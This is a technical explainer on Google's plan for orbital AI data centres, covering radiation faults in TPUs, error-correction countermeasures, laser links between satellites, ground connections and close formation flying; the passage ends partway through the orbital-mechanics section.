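Shrinking transistors has lowered some radiation risks and raised others. *Safe-NEureka* reports that each bit has become less vulnerable, but AI chips now have so many more bits and processing units that their total error rate has risen. One particle is also more likely to upset several neighbouring bits when they are closer together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that the long decline in sensitivity stops after the 5-nanometre generation of chips. A good radiation test result for one TPU therefore may not apply to its successors.

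### Particles at 650 km

Most of the radiation dose at the satellites' altitude probably comes from protons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field in the inner Van Allen belt. The belt lies mostly above 1,000 km, but it dips lower over the South Atlantic because the magnetic field is off-centre and comparatively weak there. A satellite at 650 km crosses this region, called the South Atlantic Anomaly, several times a day, for perhaps ten or fifteen minutes at a time.

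Galactic cosmic rays come from outside the solar system. Most are also protons, but some are heavier nuclei, including iron. They are much rarer than the trapped protons, but many have so much energy that no practical shield stops them. Solar storms can add large numbers of protons for hours or days. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of these particles near the equator but lets them through near the poles, and a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes close to both poles on every orbit.

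Google calculated the average of 150 rad a year with standard modelling software. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes it as a dose that Google observed in its beam test, but that test could only measure how the chips respond to a known amount of radiation, not how much radiation the orbit contains.

### Google's proton-beam test

Google used a beam of 67 MeV protons to test Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, along with a host server, the ordinary computer that feeds the chip data. The beam came from the 76-inch cyclotron at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say these are the first published radiation tests of a chip of this kind.

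The beam was 8 cm across, wide enough to cover both the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it. The TPU ran at full power and needed a large heatsink on top, so the team fired the beam from below, through about 1 mm of aluminium, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. Film that darkens under radiation confirmed that most of the protons got through. They lost varying amounts of energy on the way, so the chip received protons with a range of energies below 67 MeV, along with some neutrons and gamma rays from collisions in the metal.

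The beam's dose rate ranged from about 2 rad a minute, which delivered a year's expected dose in 75 minutes, to 1,000 rad a minute, which could deliver the five-year dose in 45 seconds. During exposure, the team ran three kinds of software. One wrote patterns to the memory and read them back, one kept the arithmetic units busy while using little memory, and one ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The memory tests recorded errors and continued. The other programs stopped at the first significant error, so the team could measure how much radiation the chip had absorbed between faults.

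The memory was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. Its stress tests began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the expected five-year total. All the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose any chip received. At Google's estimated rate, a chip would take a century in orbit to accumulate that dose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no permanent failure they could attribute to accumulated dose.

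Sudden faults were much more common. Many were silent data corruptions, wrong results that no error check reports. These came mostly from the processor's logic and its static memory (SRAM), the small, fast memory on the processor. On average, the chip absorbed about 17 rad for each silent corruption, with a range of 14.4 to 20 rad depending on the program. By the paper's conversion, 17 rad corresponds to about 130 million protons per square centimetre, which means the whole chip had an effective vulnerable area of less than one square micrometre.

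The HBM has an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let it detect and repair small errors. On average, it detected an error too large to repair about once every 44 rad, and the test stopped. This average comes from 203 events, so its statistical uncertainty is about 7%. The team could not count the repaired errors because the memory's firmware reports them only above a threshold that the manufacturer sets.

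The TPU crashed about once per 5,000 rad. The host server crashed or rebooted more often, about once per 450 rad because of its processor and once per 400 rad because of its memory.

### From one chip to ten thousand

Dividing the yearly dose by the dose per fault gives the number of faults a chip would have in a year. For silent corruption, that is 150 ÷ 17, or about nine. The last column of the table applies the rates to a job that uses 10,000 chips at once. Its figures for host faults are based on the assumption that each server feeds four TPUs.

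| Fault | Dose per fault | Faults per year | Average interval with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 per chip | 6 minutes |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip | 15 minutes |
| Chip crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 per chip | 29 hours |
| Host crash or reboot | 450 rad (processor), 400 rad (memory) | 0.7 per server | 5 hours |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the silent error rate at about one per 3 million inferences, assuming a chip completes one inference a second. Nine errors in a year of 31.6 million seconds is one in about 3.5 million, which agrees with their rounded figure. They think this rate is probably acceptable. A silent error affects one user or a small group, the user can ask again, and language models make ordinary mistakes far more often than once in 3 million answers.

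Assuming one second on one chip understates the risk for the largest models. If 64 chips spent a full minute on one problem and did nothing else, the chance of a silent corruption would be about 1 in 900. Chips normally serve many users at once, so each user's share of the risk would be smaller. But an AI agent that works on a program for hours would face a higher risk than a chatbot that answers a short question.

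Training is more vulnerable because errors can spread and persist. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and training adjusts them in many small steps. Usually, groups of chips work on different examples, and each group calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same changes. A corrupted gradient can therefore reach the whole cluster within one step, and every later step starts from the altered weights.

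The damage depends on which bit flips. Suppose one entry in a gradient is 0.01, stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that TPUs use. If the lowest bit flips, the number changes by less than 1%. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the number becomes about 3 × 10³⁶. Averaging it with ten thousand normal values still leaves about 3 × 10³², and an update of that size would ruin the model.

The errors would also come in bursts. If satellites spent a tenth of their time in the South Atlantic Anomaly and received nine tenths of their dose there, a 10,000-chip job would have a silent corruption about every 40 seconds inside the anomaly and about every 54 minutes elsewhere. Google's tight formation would make this worse for a single job, because all the satellites would cross the anomaly together. A constellation spread around the whole orbit would have only some of its chips there at any moment.

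### Do neural networks tolerate the errors?

The space engineer Andrew McCalip argues, with good reason, that AI models can tolerate some errors. Training already involves randomness, since each step uses a small random sample of the data. Designers also round numbers heavily to save memory, and rounding to the bfloat16 format can change each value by up to 0.4%. Each value in a network usually depends on a sum of thousands of others, so a small error in one has little effect.

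This argument works best for errors that are small, rare and unrelated to each other. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) investigates whether hardware faults cause errors of this kind. The study injected faults into a simulation of a modern graphics processor (GPU) at the level of individual logic gates and recorded how each fault changed the results of small test programs. This took more than three million hours of simulator time.

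Only a minority of the faults were single-bit flips. Others changed several bits, set results to zero, or produced infinities or "not a number", the marker a processor returns for an invalid calculation. A GPU runs threads in groups that move in step, and the wrong values appeared at regular intervals that matched these groups. Flipping random single bits in a neural network therefore tests it against milder faults than the hardware produces.

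A TPU arranges its arithmetic units differently, so its errors may form other patterns. But it also has circuits that many units share. *Safe-NEureka* points out that a fault in the scheduler that assigns work to the processing units can affect many of them at once. The network then receives a block of wrong values rather than a single slightly wrong value.

Some of the most extreme errors are the easiest to catch. Software can test for infinities and invalid numbers with little computation, and an absurdly large gradient is obvious. A moderate error across a block of results is harder to notice and could still push the weights in a bad direction. Google's test counted faults without measuring their effect on a finished model, so it does not show how often this would happen. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that both the effect on training and the effectiveness of countermeasures need further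 study.

McCalip's claim therefore seems reasonable for much of inference, where most errors don't last beyond the answer. For training, tolerance may make the corruptions that matter much rarer than one every six minutes, but an operator can't rely on it to handle the worst ones.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Engineers have traditionally used radiation-hardened chips, which are designed and manufactured to resist radiation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* reports that SpaceX uses hardened versions of two commercial chips in its Starlink satellites. But hardened chips are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several manufacturing generations behind them, so the paper rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. A hardened chip could still supervise the TPUs and restart them after a crash, since this requires little computing power.

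Shielding helps most against low-energy particles. A 10 mm layer of aluminium stops protons below about 50 MeV and weighs 27 kg per square metre, so a box half a metre on each side would weigh about 40 kg. Doubling the thickness would add another 40 kg but raise the threshold only to about 70 MeV, while protons in the inner belt can have hundreds of MeV. The heat pipes would still have to pass through the box. It makes more sense to use enough metal to keep the accumulated dose low and to handle the remaining faults in other ways. Fuel tanks, batteries and structure can provide part of the shield if they sit between the chips and space.

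Error-correcting codes protect stored data. In a common scheme, the memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular subset of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the memory can detect the error but not locate it. To keep flipped bits from accumulating in the same group, the system can regularly read through the memory and repair single errors, which is called scrubbing.

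This scheme needs 12.5% more memory, and it cannot correct a calculation that goes wrong before the chip stores the result, because it protects whatever value is stored. Google found that many silent corruptions began in the processor, so better memory protection alone would not remove them.

The simplest way to catch a wrong calculation is to do it twice and compare the results. If two chips give different results, the result from a third can show which one to keep. *Safe-NEureka* applies this redundancy inside an AI chip. Duplicating a whole TPU cluster would double the chips, solar panels and radiators needed for the same output, which would probably make Google's plan uneconomic.

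A checksum can test a matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of a transformer's arithmetic, at a much lower cost. Suppose that a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B to obtain C. Adding up each column of A and multiplying the resulting row by B should give the column sums of C. For example:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of matrix A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by matrix B gives (62, 72), which matches the column sums of their product, C. If a particle changed the 50 in C to 58, the second column would add up to 80 instead of 72, and the chip would detect the mismatch and repeat the multiplication.

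For square matrices with n rows, the multiplication takes about 2n³ arithmetic operations and the check about 4n². With 4,096 rows, the check adds only 0.05% to the arithmetic, although moving the data makes the actual overhead higher. Because of rounding, the two sums rarely match exactly, so the software has to accept small differences. A network's tolerance helps here because the errors that slip through are mostly small. The check does not cover the rest of the program, such as the scheduler or the exchange of data between chips.

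Some faults will still stop a job, so training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other information needed to resume. Saving more often reduces the work lost to each fault but takes up more computing time. A standard approximation gives the best interval between saves as √(2CM), where C is the time needed to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between faults. The fraction of computing time lost is then about √(2C/M).

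Silent corruptions and uncorrectable memory errors would together interrupt a 10,000-chip job about every 4.3 minutes if the software detected all of them. If each checkpoint took 10 seconds to save, the best interval between checkpoints would be 72 seconds, and the job would lose about 28% of its time, not counting restarts. Cutting the save to 1 second would reduce the loss to 9%. If faults came every three hours instead, the job would lose about 4% with the 10-second save.

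An operator therefore has a strong incentive to fix most faults without stopping the whole cluster. A chip that detects a bad multiplication can repeat it in a fraction of a second. A chip that loses part of its memory can often copy the weights from another chip, since large training jobs usually keep several copies. Checkpoints would then be needed mainly to recover from crashes and from errors that the software detected late. For late-detected errors, the operator would need a checkpoint from before the corruption, because any saved afterward would contain it too.

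Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, argue that satellites will need such recovery methods for several kinds of failure. In one of their orbital experiments, heat repeatedly interrupted a model that interprets images and text, and the system had to preserve the unfinished work. The same software could help after a radiation fault, so its overhead need not be attributed to radiation alone.

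Software can also catch errors by checking the chips' output. During training, it can monitor the size of the gradients and skip any step that looks abnormal, which wastes only that step. During inference, it can test a program the model has written by running it, or repeat a sample of requests on another chip. Regular test questions with known answers would reveal a chip that had started to make lasting errors.

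Such checks are more useful for some tasks than others. Starcloud plans to mine Bitcoin with its second spacecraft. *'We'll be the first to mine Bitcoin in space' says Nvidia-backed startup* (Tyson, 2026) reported in September that the spacecraft was due to reach orbit later in the year. A mining chip makes an enormous number of guesses, and one quick calculation can verify any successful guess. A fault usually wastes one guess. A training run has no comparable test of whether its weights are correct.

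Operators could also pause the most sensitive work in the South Atlantic Anomaly, as the Hubble Space Telescope does with its observations. If the satellites spent a tenth of their time there, pausing training would reduce its output by up to a tenth but, under the assumption above, avoid most of the faults. Switching the chips to inference during the crossing could reduce the loss further.

Together, these methods make training look possible at the fault rates Google measured. The loss of computing time could be small if checks that need little computing catch most silent errors. No one has published a test of a large training job under this combination of faults, so losing a few percent of computing time and losing a quarter of it are both plausible.

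### What the beam test left out

Google's beam contained only protons, while cosmic rays include heavier nuclei. A particle loses energy roughly in proportion to the square of its electric charge, so an iron nucleus deposits almost 700 times as much energy along its path as a proton at the same speed. It can flip many bits at once or trigger latch-up, in which a circuit conducts a large current until its power is cut. Latch-up can destroy a chip. Heavy nuclei are rare in low Earth orbit, but a fleet of thousands of chips would encounter them. Testing with a beam of heavy ions would show whether the TPU is vulnerable.

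The protons from the cyclotron also had less energy than many of those in the inner belt. That probably matters less, because Google directly measured the faults they caused and could repeat the test at a higher energy. But the difference in energy adds uncertainty when converting faults per rad in a laboratory to faults per year in orbit.

Only one chip received 15,000 rad. Chips from different production batches can respond differently, and memory from another supplier could begin to fail earlier or later than the memory Google tested. The processor's margin is so large that this variation may not matter. The memory's margin is less than a factor of three, so a thinner shield or a harsher orbit could use it up.

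A chip that absorbs its dose over five years in orbit may suffer less damage than one that receives it in minutes in a test, because some trapped charge escapes over time. But a chip in orbit will also spend those years heating and cooling in a vacuum, and the test did not combine these stresses with radiation. The combination is worth testing because heat and accumulated charge both increase leakage.

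Solar storms can also push the dose rate far above the yearly average. If a storm delivered 15 rad in one day, a tenth of the normal yearly dose, a 10,000-chip job would have a silent corruption about every ten seconds. The chips could easily survive the added dose, but the operator would probably have to pause training until the storm passed.

These gaps do little to weaken the main result on accumulated dose. *Space-CIM* (2026), a study of computing hardware for satellites, calls the TPU tests promising. Benjamin Lee's concern about error rates in the most advanced chips is harder to dismiss, because Google has measured the rate for only one chip in one kind of beam, and each new generation will need its own test.

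### AI chips already in orbit

Ordinary commercial computers have worked on the International Space Station for years, but the station flies lower than Google's planned satellites and its modules provide substantial shielding. Starcloud's first satellite was mainly meant to test whether a powerful GPU could work reliably under radiation, vacuum and repeated temperature changes, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*.

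Starcloud launched the satellite in November 2025 and reports that its H100 ran a version of Google's Gemini the following month. The chip also trained nanoGPT, a small language model designed for teaching. 新智元's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026) identifies the Google model as Gemma and adds that nanoGPT was trained on the works of Shakespeare.

The H100 survived launch and its first weeks in orbit well enough to complete a training run, which supports the idea that commercial AI chips can work there. The run is much weaker evidence of how often they make errors. If the H100 had the same silent error rate as Google's TPU, the chance of a corruption during an hour of computing would be about one in a thousand. A short training job would therefore almost certainly succeed even at an error rate that would constantly disrupt a 10,000-chip cluster.

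Google's prototype has a similar limitation, since it runs only one TPU at a time and in short bursts. If it did one 20-minute run on every orbit for a year, the beam results would predict about two silent corruptions, assuming the same shielding. Even if the predicted rate were correct, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing none, so a year without any would be weak evidence that the real rate was lower. The chips would also absorb only about 150 rad over the year, far less than Google has already tested on the ground.

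Google could learn more by running the TPUs whenever the prototype crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly, where most of the particles hit the satellite. A crossing lasts about as long as one of the prototype's runs. By running a TPU on every crossing and checking each result against a known answer, Google might observe most of the nine silent corruptions expected per chip each year. About 25 corruptions would be enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Collecting that many would take roughly three years with one chip, or less than a year on a satellite that could run all four TPUs at once.

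## Connecting the satellites by laser

To replace a data centre's cables, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want each laser link between satellites to carry about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second. Commercial links now carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second. Google's calculations suggest that ordinary data-centre equipment could reach the higher speed if the satellites fly close together, and a laboratory test supports part of that claim. How well such links would work between moving spacecraft is less certain. The connection to the ground would be far slower than the links between satellites.

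### How much data the chips exchange

A 10-terabit-per-second link between neighboring satellites would serve about 25 TPUs if each sent 400 gigabits per second, which is within the usual range for a training cluster.

A slow link between satellites could leave their chips idle for most of a training run. Suppose each satellite holds a complete copy of a model with 100 billion weights and trains it on its own share of the data. After each step, the satellites have to average their gradients. At two bytes per number, a gradient takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 terabits, and in a common method of averaging, each satellite sends about twice that amount. This takes 32 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but a third of a second at 9.6 terabits per second. If the chips compute for two seconds between exchanges, they would be idle 94% of the time with the slow link and 14% with the fast one. Software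 can reduce the wait by sending parts of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest.

### Many wavelengths in one beam

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose using the kind of transceiver that already sends data through optical fibre on Earth. Each encodes 400 gigabits per second onto infrared light of one precise wavelength. A technique called dense wavelength-division multiplexing then combines the light from many transceivers, each at a slightly different wavelength, into a single beam. At the other end, a filter separates the wavelengths, as a prism separates colours.

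Twenty-four channels spaced 100 gigahertz apart fit into half of the C-band, a range of infrared light commonly used in long-distance fibre. Together they carry 9.6 terabits per second. Spacing the channels 75 gigahertz apart could raise this to 12.8 terabits per second.

These transceivers are fast partly because they vary both the strength and the phase of the light wave, which gives 16 different signals in each of two polarisations. A receiver needs more light to distinguish 16 signals than to tell light from darkness. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that it needs about 196 photons per bit, compared with 71 for a laser that switches on and off. Each channel therefore needs about 10 microwatts of received light, and 24 channels need about 240 microwatts.

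Existing long-distance links typically receive around 1 microwatt. Beals wrote in November 2025 that Google's links would need thousands of times more light than usual, but the figures in Google's study imply roughly 150 to 240 times as much.

### How far one beam can reach

The power that arrives at a distant satellite is:

Pᵣ = Pₜ Gₜ Gᵣ (λ/4πd)² η

Pₜ is the transmitted power, λ is the wavelength and d is the distance. The gains Gₜ and Gᵣ measure how strongly the two telescopes concentrate light compared with a source that shines equally in all directions. η is the fraction of light that remains after other losses.

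Google's study assumes a 5-watt transmitter, a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres and telescopes 10 cm wide, each with a gain of about 32 billion. Other losses take half of the light. At 5,000 km, the equation gives:

Pᵣ = 5 × (3.24 × 10¹⁰)² × (1.55 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (4π × 5 × 10⁶))² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ watts

So little light arrives because the beam spreads, even from a perfect telescope of this size. After 5,000 km the spot is at least 190 m across, and the receiver collects about one part in three million of the transmitted power. Based on the study's photon figures, 1.6 microwatts of received power would support 64 gigabits per second with the data-centre signals, or 176 with simple on-off pulses. Starlink's lasers achieve similar rates, about 100 gigabits per second over distances of up to 5,400 km.

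Received power is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Raising it from 1.6 to 240 microwatts, a factor of 150, requires the satellites to be about 12 (√150) times closer. Enough light therefore arrives for all 24 channels when the satellites are within about 408 km of each other. A chart in the study puts the limit at about 300 km, where the equation gives 440 microwatts, nearly twice the minimum. An operator would want some margin like this because optics can age or get dirty.

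Satellites hundreds of kilometres apart would thus still receive enough light for a full-speed beam. Neighbours in Google's example cluster are only 100 to 200 m apart, which has other advantages.

Flying the satellites close together shortens the delay between them. Light crosses 200 m in 0.7 microseconds and 400 km in 1.3 milliseconds. Over either distance it is faster than it would be in fibre, because glass slows light by about a third. The longer delay would matter little for a single large exchange of gradients, but some ways of dividing a model require the chips to exchange partial results several times in every layer. With 400 such exchanges one after another, each training step would spend half a second waiting for light at 400 km, compared with 0.3 milliseconds at 200 m.

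### Several beams side by side

Short distances also leave room for more than one beam. The equation above assumes that the beam has spread much wider than the receiving telescope, so it no longer applies at these distances. At 1 km, nearly all the light can enter the telescope, and the equation would give a received power of 40 watts from a 5-watt laser. The designer then has to work out how small the telescopes can be.

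A narrower beam spreads faster, so small telescopes work only over short distances. The best arrangement focuses the beam slightly, so that it is narrowest halfway between the satellites and has the same radius, a, at both telescopes. The greatest distance at which this works is:

L = πa²/λ

A beam with a radius of 5 cm can travel about 5 km. Halving the radius cuts the distance to a quarter, but four of the smaller telescopes fit in the square that held one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give examples with one, four and 16 beams. The last row of the table applies their formula to neighbouring satellites 200 m apart.

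| Beams in a 10 cm square | Width of each telescope | Greatest distance | Total data rate | Allowed pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 5.1 km | 9.6 terabits per second | 1.0 microradian |
| 4 (2 × 2) | 5 cm | 1.27 km | 38 terabits per second | 2.0 microradians |
| 16 (4 × 4) | 2.5 cm | 0.32 km | 154 terabits per second | 3.9 microradians |
| 25 (5 × 5) | 2 cm | 0.20 km | 240 terabits per second | 4.9 microradians |

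Some light from each beam will reach the telescopes beside its target. The receivers in Google's design mix the incoming light with light from their own laser, which makes them respond only weakly to these stray signals. Google has also worked with parallel beams on Earth, in an optical switch called Palomar that it developed for its data centres.

Even in the ideal beam that the formula describes, about 14% of the light lies outside the radius a, and imperfect lenses and aiming errors would waste more. A satellite could tolerate these losses, because 24 channels need less than a thousandth of a watt at the receiver.

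Electricity is more likely to limit the number of beams. If each transceiver draws a plausible 20 watts, the 24 at each end of a beam need 480 watts. A satellite with one beam to each of four neighbours would use 1.9 kW. With 16 beams to each, it would use 31 kW, more than the 28 kW that Google estimates for a whole Starlink satellite. The radiators would have to shed nearly all of that 31 kW as heat. A few beams per neighbour therefore look practical, but the largest totals in the table would need much more efficient transceivers.

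### From the laboratory bench to a moving spacecraft

Google has tested the idea in a laboratory with off-the-shelf parts. One pair of transceivers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap, or 1.6 terabits per second in total. The rate in each direction was a twelfth of what Google wants from a single beam.

The result supports the claim that data-centre transceivers can work through open space instead of fibre. Nearly all the light should also arrive over 200 m in orbit, so the short test path was fairly realistic in that respect. But the test did not combine 24 channels or run several beams side by side, and its equipment sat still on a bench.

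A satellite's telescope has to stay pointed at its target. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues allow a beam to wander by a tenth of the telescope's radius. For a 10 cm telescope at 5 km, that is 5 mm, or an angle of one microradian. A telescope tilts by this angle if one edge moves a ten-thousandth of a millimetre further than the other. Coolant pumps, flexing solar panels and the spinning wheels that turn a satellite can all cause vibrations of this size. Laser terminals usually correct for such motion by tracking the incoming beam and tilting a small mirror many times a second.

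According to the study, commercial terminals already point more accurately than this while communicating over thousands of kilometres. The tolerance is also several times looser at the distances in Google's cluster (see table). Pointing one terminal at one neighbour is therefore probably manageable. It is less clear how well several terminals would work together on a satellite that also carries large solar panels and radiators.

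Those terminals would have to track constantly moving neighbours. In Google's example, the distance between two neighbours grows and shrinks twice per orbit. The geometry of these orbits implies that the direction to a neighbour also swings by up to 19° either way if the satellite keeps a fixed orientation relative to the stars. If it keeps one side towards the Earth instead, each neighbour appears to circle it once per orbit, and the terminals need a much wider field of view. In both cases the direction can change by a thousandth of a radian per second, so a terminal that stopped tracking could be off by a microradian within a millisecond.

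A cluster also has many links that can fail. If the 81 satellites form a square grid within a circle and each connects to its nearest neighbours (up to four), the cluster has 140 links and 280 terminals. If each link worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently of the others, all 140 would work at once only 87% of the time. A 10-millisecond interruption would hold up 12 gigabytes of data on a 9.6-terabit-per-second link.

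Li and colleagues note that current methods of distributed training and inference assume connections that are always on and lose no data. They argue that an orbital network cannot provide such connections because satellites come into contact only at certain times. This objection applies more to ordinary constellations than to Google's design, in which neighbouring satellites stay in range of each other.

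But even a short interruption can delay a whole synchronised exchange, because all the chips have to wait for the slowest. On a square grid, data could bypass a broken link by taking three others. The extra distance would add less than 2 microseconds of delay, but those links would already be carrying traffic, so the whole exchange would slow down. The software would have to find the new route quickly and return to the old one once the terminals had reconnected. A training job could tolerate an occasional one-second pause, but hardly one every minute.

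### The pair of satellites due in 2027

When Beals announced the laser test now due in 2027, the goal was for two satellites to "validate the use of optical inter-satellite links for distributed ML tasks", meaning machine-learning jobs that run on both satellites at once. This is harder than exchanging a test signal. The satellites would have to aim their lasers accurately enough to connect, stay connected as they move, and deliver data fast enough for chips on both to work on the same problem.

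Beals gave no target for the speed or the distance, and the value of the test depends on both. A link at 100 gigabits per second would match what commercial terminals already achieve over much longer distances. A link at 800 gigabits per second would repeat the bench test in orbit and give much better evidence for Google's approach. The full 10 terabits per second seems unlikely if the new satellites have only 1 kW of solar power, like the first prototype, because 24 transceivers at 20 watts each would use almost half of that power.

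A single pair of satellites can show how often a laser link fails and how long the terminals take to reconnect. Google could measure the reconnection time repeatedly by breaking the link on purpose, at different distances and while the pumps and wheels are running. With these measurements, engineers could simulate a cluster of 81 satellites much more reliably than from a bench test. They could not use the pair to test how a satellite tracks four neighbours at once or how traffic avoids a broken link.

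### Reaching the ground

NASA's TBIRD reached a peak rate of 200 gigabits per second, available only while the satellite was in contact with a ground station. Turyshev estimates the average rate by multiplying the peak rate by four fractions: the share of time with a station in view, the chance of a clear sky over at least one station, the share of the link's capacity left after interruptions and other overhead, and the share of requests that the stations have time to serve.

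In Turyshev's example, the peak rate is 100 gigabits per second, stations are in view 20% of the time, and 70% of the capacity is left after overhead. Each station has a clear sky half of the time, so with four stations the chance that at least one is clear is 94%. If the stations can serve every request, the average is:

100 × 0.20 × 0.94 × 0.70 × 1 ≈ 13.1 gigabits per second

With one station, the average falls to 7.0 gigabits per second. Doubling the number of stations from four to eight raises it only to 13.9, because clouds already rarely block all four at once. A faster laser helps more, since at TBIRD's peak rate of 200 gigabits per second, four stations would average about 26, or about 280 terabytes a day.

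Turyshev calls these assumptions aggressive, and the one about visibility may be the most optimistic. A satellite at 650 km is more than 10° above the horizon at a mid-latitude station only about 2% of the time. Having a station in view 20% of the time would therefore take about ten such stations, spaced far apart. Stations near the poles would help, because a dawn-dusk satellite passes them on almost every orbit. But if the stations are so far apart that only one is in view at a time, a clear sky over another station does not help during a cloudy pass.

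Stations close enough together to replace each other often have the same weather. Turyshev's model can account for this by reducing the effective number of stations. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, four stations provide about as much protection as two independent ones, and the average data rate for a 100-gigabit laser drops from 13.1 to 10.7 gigabits per second.

Scheduling is harder for a tight cluster because all its satellites pass over a station together. If each of 81 satellites needed its own connection and four stations could serve one satellite each at a time, each satellite would be connected for only 5% of the time the stations were available. It makes more sense to send all the traffic through a few gateway satellites with several ground lasers, which the fast links inside the cluster would make easy. Turyshev's reference design has one gateway for every five computing satellites.

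Another solution is to relay data through satellites that are always in contact with the ground. SpaceX plans to send results from its AI satellites down through Starlink. Google could buy a similar service, which would give its cluster a nearly continuous connection without Google having to build a worldwide network of optical stations. The relay's capacity and price would limit which jobs the cluster could accept.

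Even with direct links, large jobs are possible if most of the data stays in orbit. Uploading a training set of 15 trillion text tokens, or about 60 terabytes, would take five hours at an average of 26 gigabits per second, assuming uploads are as fast as downloads. A video collection of 10 petabytes would take about five weeks, so Google might prefer to launch it on storage drives. Downloading the finished weights of a model with 100 billion parameters would take about a minute at the average rate. In contrast, if half of the chips were on Earth, exchanging gradients in the earlier example would take two minutes for every training step.

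Software updates also have to travel over these limited links. SateLight, a system that Li and colleagues tested on the Chinese satellite BUPT-2, sends only the changed parts of an application, and the satellite rebuilds the new version on board. This reduced transmission time by 57% on average and by as much as 91%, and every update was correct.

### Which jobs need the fast links

Turyshev compares jobs by communication intensity, the number of bits that cross between space and the ground for each joule the chips use. With one 200-gigabit laser, four ground stations and chips that are busy 80% of the time, a 1 MW cluster can support about 33,000 bits per joule. A 10 MW cluster with the same laser can support a tenth of that, because ten times as much computing shares one connection.

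Written answers are far below the limit. Gaalema and colleagues estimated 0.21 joules per token for Nvidia's Rubin chip. At that rate, a 1 MW cluster would produce almost 5 million tokens a second, which is about 150 megabits of text per second, or 150 bits per joule. Requests that include pictures could exceed the limit. A 1-megabyte photograph with a 300-token answer comes to about 125,000 bits per joule, not counting the energy needed to analyse the image. Compressing the photograph before sending it would help.

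For a chatbot, the average data rate matters less than having a connection when someone asks a question. If ground stations are in view only 20% of the time, most users would have to wait for the next contact. Training runs and large batches of documents can wait that long, but live services need relays or clusters in many parts of the orbit.

The need for links between satellites follows a different pattern:

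| Job | Link between satellites | Link to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting images that the satellite itself takes | None | Less than sending all the images |
| Answering questions with a model that fits on one satellite | None | Small, but nearly continuous |
| Answering questions with a model divided by layers among satellites | A few gigabits per second | Small, but nearly continuous |
| Training with an exchange after every step | About 10 terabits per second | Large upload at the start, little afterwards |
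| Training with an exchange after every 100 steps | An average of about 16 gigabits per second | Large upload at the start, little afterwards |

Some satellites already do jobs of the first kind. Li and colleagues cite Φsat-1, a European Space Agency satellite that used AI to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth. SpaceX's AI satellites also run each job on a single satellite, but on a larger scale.

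Even a model too large for one satellite does not always need Google's fast links, because an operator can put the first layers on one satellite and the next layers on another. For each token, the first satellite sends a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers, or about 256,000 bits. At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 2.6 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of commercial lasers.

The case for a tight cluster is strongest when the satellites exchange results after every training step. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention research on training methods that communicate less, as a way to cope with network faults. If the satellites in the earlier example worked alone for 100 steps before combining their results, each would send 3.2 terabits every 200 seconds, an average of 16 gigabits per second. Commercial lasers could handle that rate between satellites hundreds or thousands of kilometres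 apart.

Such methods, however, require each satellite to be able to train a complete copy of the model. For 100 billion weights, that takes about 1.6 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 50 Trillium chips with 32 gigabytes each. The copies' weights also diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing. If researchers can keep that reduction small for the largest models, Google would have much less reason to fly its satellites 100 m apart.

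## Flying satellites a few hundred metres apart

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues keep the laser links short by placing one satellite at the centre of their 81-satellite cluster and the others up to 1 km away, all in the same orbital plane. Fortune (2025) compares the cluster to 81 cars racing round a speedway at 17,500 miles per hour, spaced about a safe highway braking distance apart.

Flying satellites a few hundred metres apart is less dangerous than it sounds, because they all travel in almost the same direction at almost the same speed. The outermost satellites move at about 1 m per second at most relative to the central one, which is a walking pace. Neighbours move at 0.1 to 0.2 m per second relative to each other. Google has to maintain this formation for years on little fuel, and keep the satellites apart when one fails.

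### Why the satellites circle each other

A satellite can't simply stay 100 m above another one. The higher orbit takes longer, so the upper satellite steadily falls behind. In 1965 the astronaut James McDivitt tried to steer Gemini IV to a nearby orbiting booster. He thrust towards the booster, but it seemed to move away and downward (Carroll, 2019, *The Delicate Dance of Orbital Rendezvous*). A forward thrust raises a spacecraft's orbit, which slows its progress round the Earth.

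Two satellites stay together if their orbits take the same time, which requires orbits of the same average size but not the same shape. If one orbit is circular and the other slightly elliptical, the second satellite moves faster when it is below the first, so it pulls ahead, and slower when it is above, so it drops back. Seen from the first satellite, the second travels round a loop once per orbit, even though the gravitational pull between them is far too weak to matter.

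The Hill–Clohessy–Wiltshire equations describe this motion relative to a satellite on a circular orbit:

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ

ÿ = −2nẋ

z̈ = −n²z

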